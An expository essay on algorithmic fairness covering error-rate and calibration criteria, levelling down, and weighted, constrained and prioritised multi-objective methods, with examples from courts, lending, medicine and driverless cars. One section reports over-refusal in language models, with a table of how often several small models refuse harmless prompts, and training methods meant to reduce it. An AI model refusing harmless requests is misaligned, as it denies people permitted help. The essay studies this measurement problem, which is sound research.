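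Suppose a court detained people from one group at a risk of 50% and people from another at 33%. By the threshold rule, the court would be treating a needless detention as equally bad as a mistaken release in the first group, but only half as bad in the second. Long points out that equalising false positive rates usually requires a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate. Some people in that group would then be detained while equally risky people in the other group were released.

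Long's main example is a teacher marking essays for two classes. One class has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the other has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. Whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20% chance that the essay deserved an A. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the stronger class, 2 of them wrong, and 20 in the weaker class, 4 of them wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of A essays that get a B, is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%, in the stronger class and 4 in 10, or 40%, in the weaker one.

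Filbert, who is in the weaker class, wrote an A essay and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long denies that he can complain about being in the weaker class, because the teacher would have given the same essay the same grade in the stronger one. If the teacher had marked the stronger class more harshly, so that 3 of its 12 Bs were wrong, Filbert would have had reason to prefer his own class even though its false positive rate was still higher (40% against 15%). Long concludes that if a higher false positive rate gives people no reason to wish they belonged to another group, they cannot complain that it is unfair between groups.

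The argument works for Filbert because moving him to another class would leave his essay unchanged. Race is different because a black defendant whose neighbourhood police patrolled more heavily may have more past arrests than a white defendant who behaved the same way. The black defendant therefore has a reason to prefer the other group's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related problem that David Gray Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find that harder to show.

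Long also argues from a hypothetical case that doesn't depend on Filbert's preferences, in which an agency uses COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of arrest. Black people would then benefit more often from false positives. Equalising the false positive rates would mean raising the threshold for black recipients, so some of them would get nothing while white people at the same risk got money. The criterion therefore helps a disadvantaged group in one setting and hurts it in another. This is a strong objection to using equal false positive rates as a general test, but a weaker one to using them only where a flag leads to a penalty.

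Equal error rates may seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. If a caving guide has 120 places and knows that 50 men and 100 women are all short enough to go, each of them should have the same 20% chance of missing out. Long replies that a court doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it cannot hold a lottery among them and can only respond in the same way to the same evidence.

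### Hedden's coins and Hu's reply

Long's case assumes that calibration matters to fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests this by describing a plainly fair predictor and checking which criteria it violates. Everyone in a population receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labelled chances.

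| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Although the base rates are the same, the predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers and satisfies only calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, though nobody has treated the people in that room badly. Error rates depend on how many clear cases a group contains, as well as on how a system treats the borderline ones. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) brought this problem into the debate about algorithms.

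The coin example also shows a limit to Long's claim that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. If 11 of the 12 better coins in room A landed heads instead of 9, and were labeled accordingly, the room's base rate would rise to 60% and its false positive rate would fall to 12.5%.

Hedden needs only one fair system that breaks a criterion to prove that fairness doesn't always require it. The example can't show that the criterion is irrelevant to race or sex, because race and sex affect people's lives and a random room doesn't. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a similar reply, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness criteria. Hedden accepts that real groups differ from rooms, and that a broken criterion can be evidence of unfairness elsewhere in the system.

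The usual argument for calibration is that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that half the men and half the women with a score of 30% are younger people, and that within each sex 40% of the younger people and 20% of the older ones are arrested again. The score is calibrated by sex, but it is too low for the younger people and too high for the older ones. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, so defenders of calibration by sex have to explain why it should settle what the score means for a particular young woman. Hu points out that other group criteria face the same problem. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, also rejects the view that fairness requires calibration.

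Calibration can also require a system to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, the only calibrated method would be to score people by their room. Hedden would rather allow this than give up calibration, but many people would rather give up calibration when the groups are races.

### Hellman's case for unequal errors as evidence

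In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration and precision mainly bear on what people should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do. Since the right action depends on the costs of false positives and false negatives, Hellman looks for signs that a system gives those costs different weights for different groups.

Hellman proposes looking for signs of unfairness in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In an invented example, a medical test is about 75% precise for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. It wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and misses 9% of sick ones, a ratio of about 6.5. For the Blues, it wrongly flags 8% of the healthy and misses 58% of the sick, a ratio of about 0.14. If the test decided who went to prison, it would look as if someone had adopted a much harsher standard of proof for the Greens.

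Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. The ratio depends on the mix of people tested, so the same standard can produce very different ratios. If police arrested a hundred people at random, a fair court would free nearly all of them, and its error ratio would differ greatly from its ratio for people arrested on strong evidence. In the Philadelphia forecast described earlier, the error ratio also differed from the cost ratio behind the decisions. Equal error ratios and cost-ratio parity are therefore different criteria, and Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves.

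The data may be wrong. COMPAS predicts arrests, and if police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference in offending. Or the data may be right but reflect an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them suffer again for what someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

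Long accepts the problem with arrest data but describes it as miscalibration, because a score that is accurate for arrests may be inaccurate for crimes. The remedy is then to correct the score. Equalising false positive rates would be a poor substitute, since the adjustment would depend on the base rates and not on how biased the police are. Arrest records might also exaggerate offending in a group with a low base rate, and equalising the rates would then move that group's threshold in the wrong direction.

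This reply doesn't cover compounding injustice, which can occur even when the score is perfectly accurate. Hedden would seek a remedy outside the predictor, such as reparations, criminal justice reform or a different threshold for jailing people. Hellman thinks past injustice is also a reason to hesitate before using the data at all.

An unequal ratio is weak evidence of unfairness on its own, because almost any imperfect system will produce one when base rates differ. It is more useful for deciding what to investigate. In Broward County, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates, so the important question is how the recorded base rates came to differ.

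Aziz Huq, a legal scholar, would compare a system's effects on whole communities instead of on the people it scores. Victims of violent crime often belong to the same racial group as the offender, so a system that wrongly detains more black people might still benefit black people overall by preventing crime. Hellman replies that fairness to the people scored is a separate matter, because a benefit to their neighbours doesn't answer the complaint of someone the system wrongly detained.

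In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, rather than on outcomes. They argue that attitudes to error express this concern, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal concern. Their view explains why people resent a careless or hostile decision more than an unlucky one. But the same ratio can result from many combinations of concern, base rates and the share of cases that are clear, so an observer would still have to ask how the designer chose the threshold.

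### How error costs change the comparison

The criteria compare error rates, which don't reflect how much each error matters. In the table of groups A and B, suppose a false positive does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, as might be the case in screening for a dangerous disease. Misses then do 2,000 units of harm in group A and 800 in group B, while false positives do 100 and 40. Because false positives account for less than 5% of the harm in each group, closing the gap between the false positive rates of 20% and 5% would reduce the harm very little, and changing the thresholds to close it could add misses, which matter far more. If false positives were the worse error, as in deciding whom to imprison, the same gap would be the main concern.

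Error costs also determine which rates are worth comparing. When a car brakes for an empty road, there is no pedestrian to assign to a group. Misses directly endanger pedestrians, so testers compare detection rates for children and adults.

If scores are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm in every group, cost-ratio parity leads to a single threshold for everyone. That threshold gives everyone's errors the same weight and minimises total harm, which is the best argument for letting error rates differ between groups.

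Neither condition is safe to assume. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with that score gives white defendants a 20% chance of needless detention and black defendants a 40% chance. Costs can differ too, and Long thinks that pretrial detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities. If a needless detention is as bad as a mistaken release for one group and 1.5 times as bad for another, the detention thresholds should be 50% and 60%, whatever the groups' base rates.

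Someone also has to decide whose costs to count. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as a lender's profits. A bank that sets one threshold to maximise profit counts only its own losses from each refusal. A refusal might leave a poor applicant without a home and a rich applicant spending a few days finding another bank, but the bank would treat the two refusals as equal. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare.

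### Levelling down

A system can also achieve equal error rates by becoming worse for one group. Suppose a program misses 10% of skin cancers on light skin and 30% on dark skin. A clinic could equalise the miss rates by blurring its photographs of light skin until the program missed 30% of those cancers too. Out of every 1,000 patients with cancers on light skin, 200 more would go undiagnosed, and no patient with dark skin would be better off.

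Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in one way, even when it harms some people and helps nobody. Many people find it hard to see any improvement in the blurred photographs. Berk and colleagues raise the same worry about risk assessment algorithms, which can satisfy a fairness criterion while leaving every group equally worse off.

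Some egalitarians accept that the blurring makes things better in one way, by increasing equality, but deny that this justifies it. The philosopher Larry Temkin holds that equality is one value among several, so the loss of health can easily outweigh the gain in equality. A designer who agrees could weigh a gap in error rates against other harms but could not make equal error rates an absolute constraint.

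Others think the wrong is neglecting people whom the system could serve better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without an unreasonable loss for the advantaged group. Developers can satisfy this principle by collecting more photographs of dark skin, but not by blurring the photographs. The principle also gives them a reason to search for a less discriminatory model before accepting a gap in accuracy. Its weakness is that "unreasonable" is undefined, so it is unclear how large a loss is acceptable.

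Relational egalitarians care less about equal shares than about whether people stand as equals in their society. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) applies this idea to pretrial risk assessment and argues that most fairness criteria equalise some form of accuracy, which is not enough for equal justice. On this view, the blurred photographs achieve nothing of value. Relational egalitarians could also condemn a system with equal error rates if it helped keep one group under closer control than others.

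Most real adjustments are less clear-cut than the blurring. Raising the detention threshold for a group with a high false positive rate spares some of its members a needless detention but allows some additional crimes. This isn't strictly levelling down, because some people gain. The dispute is about whether their gain is worth the loss to others.

Berk and colleagues try to avoid making either group of defendants worse off. They forecast arrests for violent crime using data on 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing where an American court presents the charges. Their method adjusts the data on black offenders to resemble that on white offenders, and a classifier then treats both groups as it treats white offenders. They report that black offenders gain as a group and white offenders lose nothing, which would be a Pareto improvement. However, the comparison covers only the people the algorithm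 scores and leaves out victims, who would be harmed if the adjustment hides a real difference in risk.

### Looser and narrower criteria

Some researchers have tried to weaken the conflicting criteria instead of choosing between them. Fabian Beigang proposed in 2023 to compare people who match in every respect except group membership. Matching can remove the difference in base rates, so equal precision and equalised odds could both hold among the matched people. But someone has to decide what to match on. If black and white loan applicants have different incomes partly because of their race, matching on income removes part of what the comparison was supposed to detect.

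Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, replace exact equality with a tolerance. Their system minimises

Σ *W*ᵢ(*α* FNRᵢ + *β* FPRᵢ),

where *W*ᵢ is the share of the population in group *i*, and *α* and *β* are the weights on the two errors. The false negative rates may differ between groups by no more than a set amount, such as five percentage points. The tolerance makes solutions easier to find and can improve accuracy, and the formula forces someone to state the weights openly.

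However, those weights are not the cost ratio in the threshold rule, because they apply to error rates rather than numbers of people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 1%, a miss rate of 10% affects one person and a false positive rate of 10% affects 99. With equal weights, the formula counts these as equally bad, so an agency using it for that group would give one miss the same weight as 99 false positives, even if it meant to weigh each error equally.

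Choosing a tolerance also doesn't determine which groups to compare. Wu and colleagues note that a survey might record 6 religions, 7 races and 20 countries of origin, which makes 840 combinations. If an agency scored 10,000 people, the average combination would contain about 12 people, perhaps one or two of whom have the condition. A single miss could move a group's false negative rate by 50 or 100 percentage points, so a five-point tolerance would be meaningless for groups this small.

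## Combining objectives by weights, limits and priorities

Wu and colleagues use a formula for criminal justice that adds up weighted error rates and limits the gap between groups. Designers can also rank their goals in strict order, or work out the best available compromises and let people choose among them. The choice of method can change which option is selected from the same list.

### Weighted sums

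Scalarisation turns several objectives into one number so that a program can rank the options. The usual method is a weighted sum. The designer gives each objective a weight. The system multiplies an option's score on each objective by that objective's weight, adds the results and takes the option with the highest total.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, imagine a driverless car whose passenger is short of money, in no hurry and prone to back pain. The weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. At a speed bump, braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on these objectives, so its weighted sum is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1, for a weighted sum of 0, so the car brakes. If the passenger were in a hurry and the weights for speed and comfort were swapped, the sums would be 0.25 for braking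 and 1.8 for accelerating, so the car would accelerate.

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. If a designer switched the speed score from kilometres per hour to metres per second, every speed figure would be divided by 3.6, and speed would count for less under the same weights.

### A policy that no weights select

Suppose a service has two users and three possible policies, which give the users benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight of *w* on the first user and 1 − *w* on the second, the policies score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the first two policies always scores 5 or more, so (4, 4) never has the highest score, whatever the weights. It is still on the Pareto frontier, because switching to either of the other policies would leave one user with nothing.

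On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge, so no value of *w* selects (4, 4). If the third policy gave (6, 6) instead, any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

Someone who prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) thinks that 4 units for the second user matter more than 6 for the first. If they also prefer (4, 4) to (0, 10), they think that 4 units for the first user matter more than 6 for the second. Fixed weights can't express both judgements, but the judgements are consistent if a unit matters more to a person who would otherwise have nothing. Scores that reward equal distributions can express both.

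Tossing a coin between the first two policies would give each user 5 on average, which is better than 4. Deschamps and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a delivery company serves two large clients and randomly picks which one to favour on each run. The clients do equally well over many runs, but on each run one gets nothing and might cancel its contract. If a truck could alternate between clients during a run, it could deliver 5 to each, and there would be no reason to choose (4, 4).

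The same problem can arise when developers train neural networks. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple example in which the goal is to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, for angles from 0 to 90 degrees. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Minimising the weighted sum cos *x* + *c* sin *x* gives 90 degrees for every weight *c* below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for every weight above 1, which sacrifices more of the objective than the limit requires. Developers usually can't check in advance whether a real trade-off has this shape, because checking means solving the problem with the limit.

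### Limits and their implied exchange rates

The designer can instead maximise one objective subject to a limit on another. Giving the first user as much as possible, provided the second gets at least 4, selects (4, 4). Raising the limit to 5 selects (0, 10), because no other policy gives the second user that much.

A limit implies how much one goal is worth in terms of another, even though it doesn't state this directly. Take the 10,000 invented encounters grouped earlier by the estimated probability of a pedestrian, and suppose a designer wants as few false brakes as possible while missing at most 10 of the 100 pedestrians. The car brakes in every encounter rated 0.20 or higher, which leaves 15 misses. To catch five more pedestrians, it also has to brake in five-ninths of the encounters rated 0.06, which adds 78 false brakes, or about 16 for each additional pedestrian caught.

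| Misses allowed | False brakes needed | False brakes saved by allowing one more miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 4 |
| 10 | 163 | 16 |
| 5 | 325 | 99 |
| 1 | 5,261 | 4,639 |

The last column gives the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the objective would improve if the designer loosened the limit by one unit. The multiplier is also the cost ratio implied by the limit. A regulator who allows 10 misses is in effect treating a missed pedestrian as about 16 times as bad as a false brake, and one who allows 5 is treating it as 99 times as bad, perhaps without knowing it. The multiplier is zero if the system would meet the limit without being required to.

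Weights and limits behave differently when conditions change. In fog, a braking system finds it harder to tell pedestrians from clear road. If the weight on a miss is fixed, the system misses more pedestrians. A fixed limit keeps the number of misses the same, but the system has to give up more on its other objectives to prevent each additional miss. A limit also gives no credit for doing better than it requires, and a limit of ten misses rules out an eleventh however much the other objectives would gain. If no option meets the limit, the method returns no answer, so a car needs a fallback.

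Ramirez and colleagues prefer limits for non-negotiable requirements, partly because people can check them. If a company loosens a stated limit, people can see that the requirement has changed, but a lowered weight can pass for routine tuning. Finding the right weight can also take repeated training. In one of their examples, a developer who wanted at least half of a network's parameters to be zero needed seven full training runs to find a weight that produced roughly that share.

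Training with a limit usually means letting the weight adjust itself. The weight *λ* starts at zero, and after each step the program replaces it with

max(0, *λ* + *η*(*g* − *ε*)),

where *g* is the current value of the limited quantity, *ε* is the limit and *η* is a step size. The weight rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Ramirez and colleagues tried this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tested landed on the target, whereas the adjustable weight did so for a wide range of step sizes.

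This technique can still miss options like (4, 4). At any moment the program maximises a weighted sum, so with the three policies above it would alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in *λ* to reach the right answer in the cosine problem. They also accept that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, and that weights may suit goals that are only preferences.

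### Harmful answers and needless refusals in language models

Developers of language models use the same method to balance helpfulness against harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the standard version, Safe RLHF, which learns two scores from human judgements, a reward *r* for helpful answers and a cost *c* for harmful ones. Training then maximises average *r* while keeping average *c* at or below a limit *d*.

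A model can meet a limit on average cost even if a few of its answers are terrible. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Some later methods are stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) applied limits to each prompt separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one, while requiring the probability of refusal to be above one limit for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. The second limit guards against over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Each training example has its own multiplier, so training puts the most weight on the prompts for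 which the limits are hardest to meet.

The resulting model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate in a standard comparison of helpfulness fell by 5%. With a limit on the average, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. On a second set of prompts, an automatic classifier judged 96% of the model's responses harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two models with average limits. The win rate covers ordinary instructions, so it is only indirect evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

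Hounie and colleagues also let the program exceed a limit by an amount *u*, with a penalty proportional to *u*² added to the objective. A larger weight on *u*² brings the limit closer to a hard one. This keeps a few examples that cannot meet the limits from ruining the model, but someone again has to choose a weight.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models. The table shows results for five of these models, all small and much less capable than the best models of 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

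| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does better than Llama and Airavata on both errors, so no choice of weights would favour either of them over Qwen. Of these five models, Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek form the frontier. Across all 21 models the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), but each developer still faces a trade-off between them when making a particular model more or less cautious. Differences in how well models recognise harmful requests can hide this trade-off. The figures for harmful answers are less certain than those for refusals, because the two language models that acted as judges often disagreed about harmful answers.

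A weighted sum can rank the models on the frontier. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) scores models by a weighted average of the two kinds of error. It weights them equally by default and suggests a weight of 0.3 to 0.5 on safety for uses such as coding assistants. With the rates in the table, this average ranks Falcon ahead of DeepSeek whenever the weight on safety is above about 0.24, so the order is the same across the whole suggested range.

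### Strict priority and tolerance bands

With a strict priority order, the designer ranks the objectives instead of setting weights or limits. The system keeps only the options that are best on the first objective, uses the second to break ties, and continues down the list. This appeals to people who think no amount of comfort could justify a death, since they can rank collision risk first and comfort below it.

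But ties hardly ever occur when the first objective is a probability, so the second objective rarely affects the choice. Suppose that one route carries a collision risk of 1.00 in a million and takes 20 minutes, while another carries a risk of 0.99 in a million and takes an hour. The car takes the slower route, and would do so however long it took. In the three-policy example, giving the first user priority selects (10, 0), and would still do so if a fourth policy offered (9.9, 1,000).

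A tolerance band makes the priority less strict. The system keeps every option whose score on the first objective is close enough to the best, then chooses among them by the second objective. With a band of 0.05 in a million, the car would treat the two routes as equally safe and take the 20-minute one. It seems reasonable to make the band as wide as the measurement error, because nobody can tell a risk of 1.00 in a million from one of 0.99.

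Choosing a wider band means deciding how much safety to give up. With a band of 0.05 in a million, the car will take that much extra risk to save one second, but no more than that even to save a day. Over a billion trips, this could lead to up to 50 extra collisions.

Bands can also produce inconsistent choices. Suppose three routes have risks of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 in a million and travel times of 30, 20 and 10 minutes. In pairwise comparisons with the same band, the second route beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third. Measuring the band from the safest route avoids this cycle and selects the second route. But if roadworks then closed the first route, which the car wasn't going to use, the second would become the safest, the third would fall within its band, and the car would switch to the third.

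Many systems mix these methods. The NAVSIM score described earlier combines a weighted sum with something like a limit, since leaving the road scores zero. A vehicle planner may cap risk and then choose the manoeuvre with the lowest weighted cost among those within the cap.

### Leaving the choice to people

A designer who doesn't want to choose weights in advance can find the options on the Pareto frontier and show them to the people responsible. This postpones the judgement until those people can see what they would give up with each compromise.

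The list of options can become too long to be useful. If two options differ at random on *k* unrelated objectives, the chance that the first beats the second on all of them is 1 in 2*ᵏ*. This chance is 1 in 4 for two objectives but about 1 in 1,000 for ten, so with many objectives almost every option is on the frontier.

Computing the whole frontier can also take too long, and many algorithms look only for the options that are best under some weighted sum. Deschamps and colleagues note that some papers give this smaller set the same name as the full frontier. A committee given such a list for the three-policy example would see (10, 0) and (0, 10) but would not learn that (4, 4) was possible.

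*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for lenders that takes few resources. Using American mortgage data from 2021, it compares whole families of models instead of fine-tuning one, and uses a trade-off curve to balance fairness and accuracy. The method builds on earlier work that weighed wider access to credit against harm to minority borrowers.

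In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study yes-or-no decisions about people in different groups. One objective is the decision-maker's benefit, and the other is a single measure of fairness, such as the gap between the groups' average benefits. They prove that every rule on the frontier sets a threshold on each person's probability of success, and that the threshold may differ between groups. Requiring a single threshold, as Long argues for, would therefore rule out much of the frontier.

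This makes the frontier easy to compute once the distribution of probabilities in each group is known. A program tries every combination of thresholds on a fine grid, calculates both objectives and discards the dominated combinations. Wilms and Heitz tested 4 million combinations, using 1,000 thresholds for each of two groups and rules that select people either above or below a threshold.

Some of the rules on the frontier are strange. One example could describe a hospital that gains 1 by treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 by treating a healthy one, so it does best by treating patients whose chance of being sick is above one third. Treatment does a sick patient 1 unit of good and a healthy patient 1 unit of harm. Once the gap in average benefit between groups has to be below 0.18, the frontier consists of rules that treat people in one group only if their chance of being sick is *below*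 a threshold.

This happens because treatment can harm a patient and still benefit the hospital. Treating a patient with a 40% chance of being sick, for example, does the patient 0.2 units of harm on average but earns the hospital 0.1. By treating such patients in the better-off group and turning away those most likely to be sick, the hospital makes that group worse off and narrows the gap while giving up as little as possible itself. This levelling down is on the frontier because no other rule earns the hospital more with so small a gap. But when Wilms and Heitz measured fairness by the gap in treatment rates instead, every rule on the frontier selected people above a threshold.

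A system can apply different thresholds to different groups even when it isn't given group membership. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that predicted high incomes without data on which group each person belonged to. When the algorithm had to reduce the gap in selection rates, it learned something close to a separate threshold for each group, presumably because other information was correlated with membership. A law that forbids separate thresholds may therefore be hard to enforce by looking only at a system's inputs.

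### How steep the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is

In theory, a decision-maker should be able to start narrowing a gap between groups with little loss. A person exactly at the decision-maker's best threshold brings no net gain or loss. The hospital above gains only 0.01 from treating a patient with a 34% chance of being sick, but 0.40 from treating one with a 60% chance. Moving the threshold slightly therefore loses almost nothing, and each further step loses more.

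Under American discrimination law, a firm's liability can depend on how much it could reduce a gap without losing accuracy. If a lender's model approves one group less often, the lender can defend it as a business necessity. A rejected applicant can still win by showing that another model would have served the business equally well with a smaller gap. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm. The test resembles a priority order with a tolerance band, in which business performance comes first and a smaller gap is preferred among models that perform well enough.

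In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) tested how much models differ when a developer repeats the training with different random choices. They trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples for every combination of three public datasets (on income, employment and mortgages) and three standard kinds of model. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one kind of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

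That spread probably overstates what a large lender could gain. Each sample contained only 3,000 people, and models trained on more data usually differ less from one another. A developer also has to find the better models using limited test data, and a small gap in testing may be due to chance.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested such a search on new data. They drew up to 100 retrained models at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people and checked it on another. On the income data, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about 1 point or less for random forests, which also became slightly more useful to the firm. They found no reliable improvement on the much smaller German loan dataset, where the gap was already tiny. Samad and colleagues report larger gains from changing the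 training method itself. In their earlier work on mortgage models, this cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy.

A lender might still argue that its model is so good that any fairer one would have to be worse. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. They score a model by its true positive rate minus *λ* times its false positive rate, and prove that a rule with no gap in selection rates can match any score up to

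*U*ₘₐₓ = 1 − min[*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋] × (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their base rates (*b*₁ > *b*₂), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay.

Take the two groups of 1,000 from the earlier table, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and suppose that the condition is repaying a loan and a flag is an approval. With *λ* = 1, the maximum score for a rule with equal approval rates is 1 − (1,000/1,300) × 0.3, or about 0.77. That rule would approve all 700 people who would repay, plus 300 people in the second group who would not. The system in the table scores lower, at 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69.

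The answer depends on how the lender measures performance. The equal rule makes 300 errors and the original system makes 280, so closing the gap completely reduces plain accuracy. The equal rule also requires knowing in advance who will repay. The theorem therefore shows only that a fairer model is mathematically possible, and Laufer and colleagues don't claim that a lender could always build one.

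They also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A lender that can accept or reject each of 50 types of applicant has about a million billion possible rules. Finding one that balances the groups without lowering performance can be as hard as picking numbers from a long list so that they add up to an exact total.

This is a weak excuse for not searching, because approximate answers are much easier to find. Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap. If the law counts only alternatives that are significantly better, a firm that has come close enough faces little legal risk from the decision rules it missed.

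A court also cannot judge alternatives by past data alone. With hindsight, anyone could write a rule that perfectly predicts outcomes in the lender's old data and has no gap among its recent applicants, by treating each known person individually. Such a rule would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative could reasonably have been expected to work on new people.

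A firm also needs to know when it has searched enough. Hays and colleagues would have it continue until the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is worth less than the cost of training that model. The firm doesn't know the expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper bound. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − ((*t* − 1)/*δ* + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

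where *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails at some point in the search. With *δ* = 0.05, this is about 7.4% after 100 models. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, one more model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.74 points, and after 1,000 models by at most 0.1 points. In the experiments the true gains ran out sooner, falling to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60.

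The decision to stop training models implies an exchange rate, just as a limit does. Hays and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $0.00004 to train. If a lender with similar costs stopped after five models, when a sixth was still likely to narrow the gap noticeably, it would be treating a narrower gap as worth very little money. Models trained on millions of loans cost far more, so a lender that uses them could reasonably make the same decision.

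## Scoring whole distributions with welfare functions

Weighted sums cause a further problem when each objective is a different person's benefit, because the weights stay the same however much each person already has. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical logistics company whose software maximises completed deliveries. Total deliveries rise, but some places get much worse service than before. When the engineers give those places more weight, the software starts neglecting others.

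A welfare function scores the whole distribution, so the value of one more delivery can depend on how many a place already gets. Its input is a vector of returns, *v* = (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ), with one entry for each person or group. A return is the total reward a person or group receives over an episode, such as a day of deliveries.

### The main welfare functions

In the table, *v*₍₁₎ is the lowest return, *v*₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on.

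| Welfare function | Score | Moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ | A unit of benefit counts the same whoever gets it |
| Maximin | *v*₍₁₎ | Only the worst-off person's position matters |
| Leximin | Compare *v*₍₁₎, then *v*₍₂₎ if there is a tie, and so on | The worse off have absolute priority, but everyone counts |
| Generalised Gini | *w*₁*v*₍₁₎ + … + *w*ₙ*v*₍ₙ₎, with *w*₁ > … > *w*ₙ > 0 | A unit counts for more the lower a person's rank |
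| Nash | (*v*₁ × … × *v*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | Equal percentage gains count equally |
| Alpha-fair | Σ *v*ᵢ^(1−*α*)/(1−*α*), or Σ log *v*ᵢ if *α* = 1 | A unit counts for more the less a person has, and *α* sets how much more |

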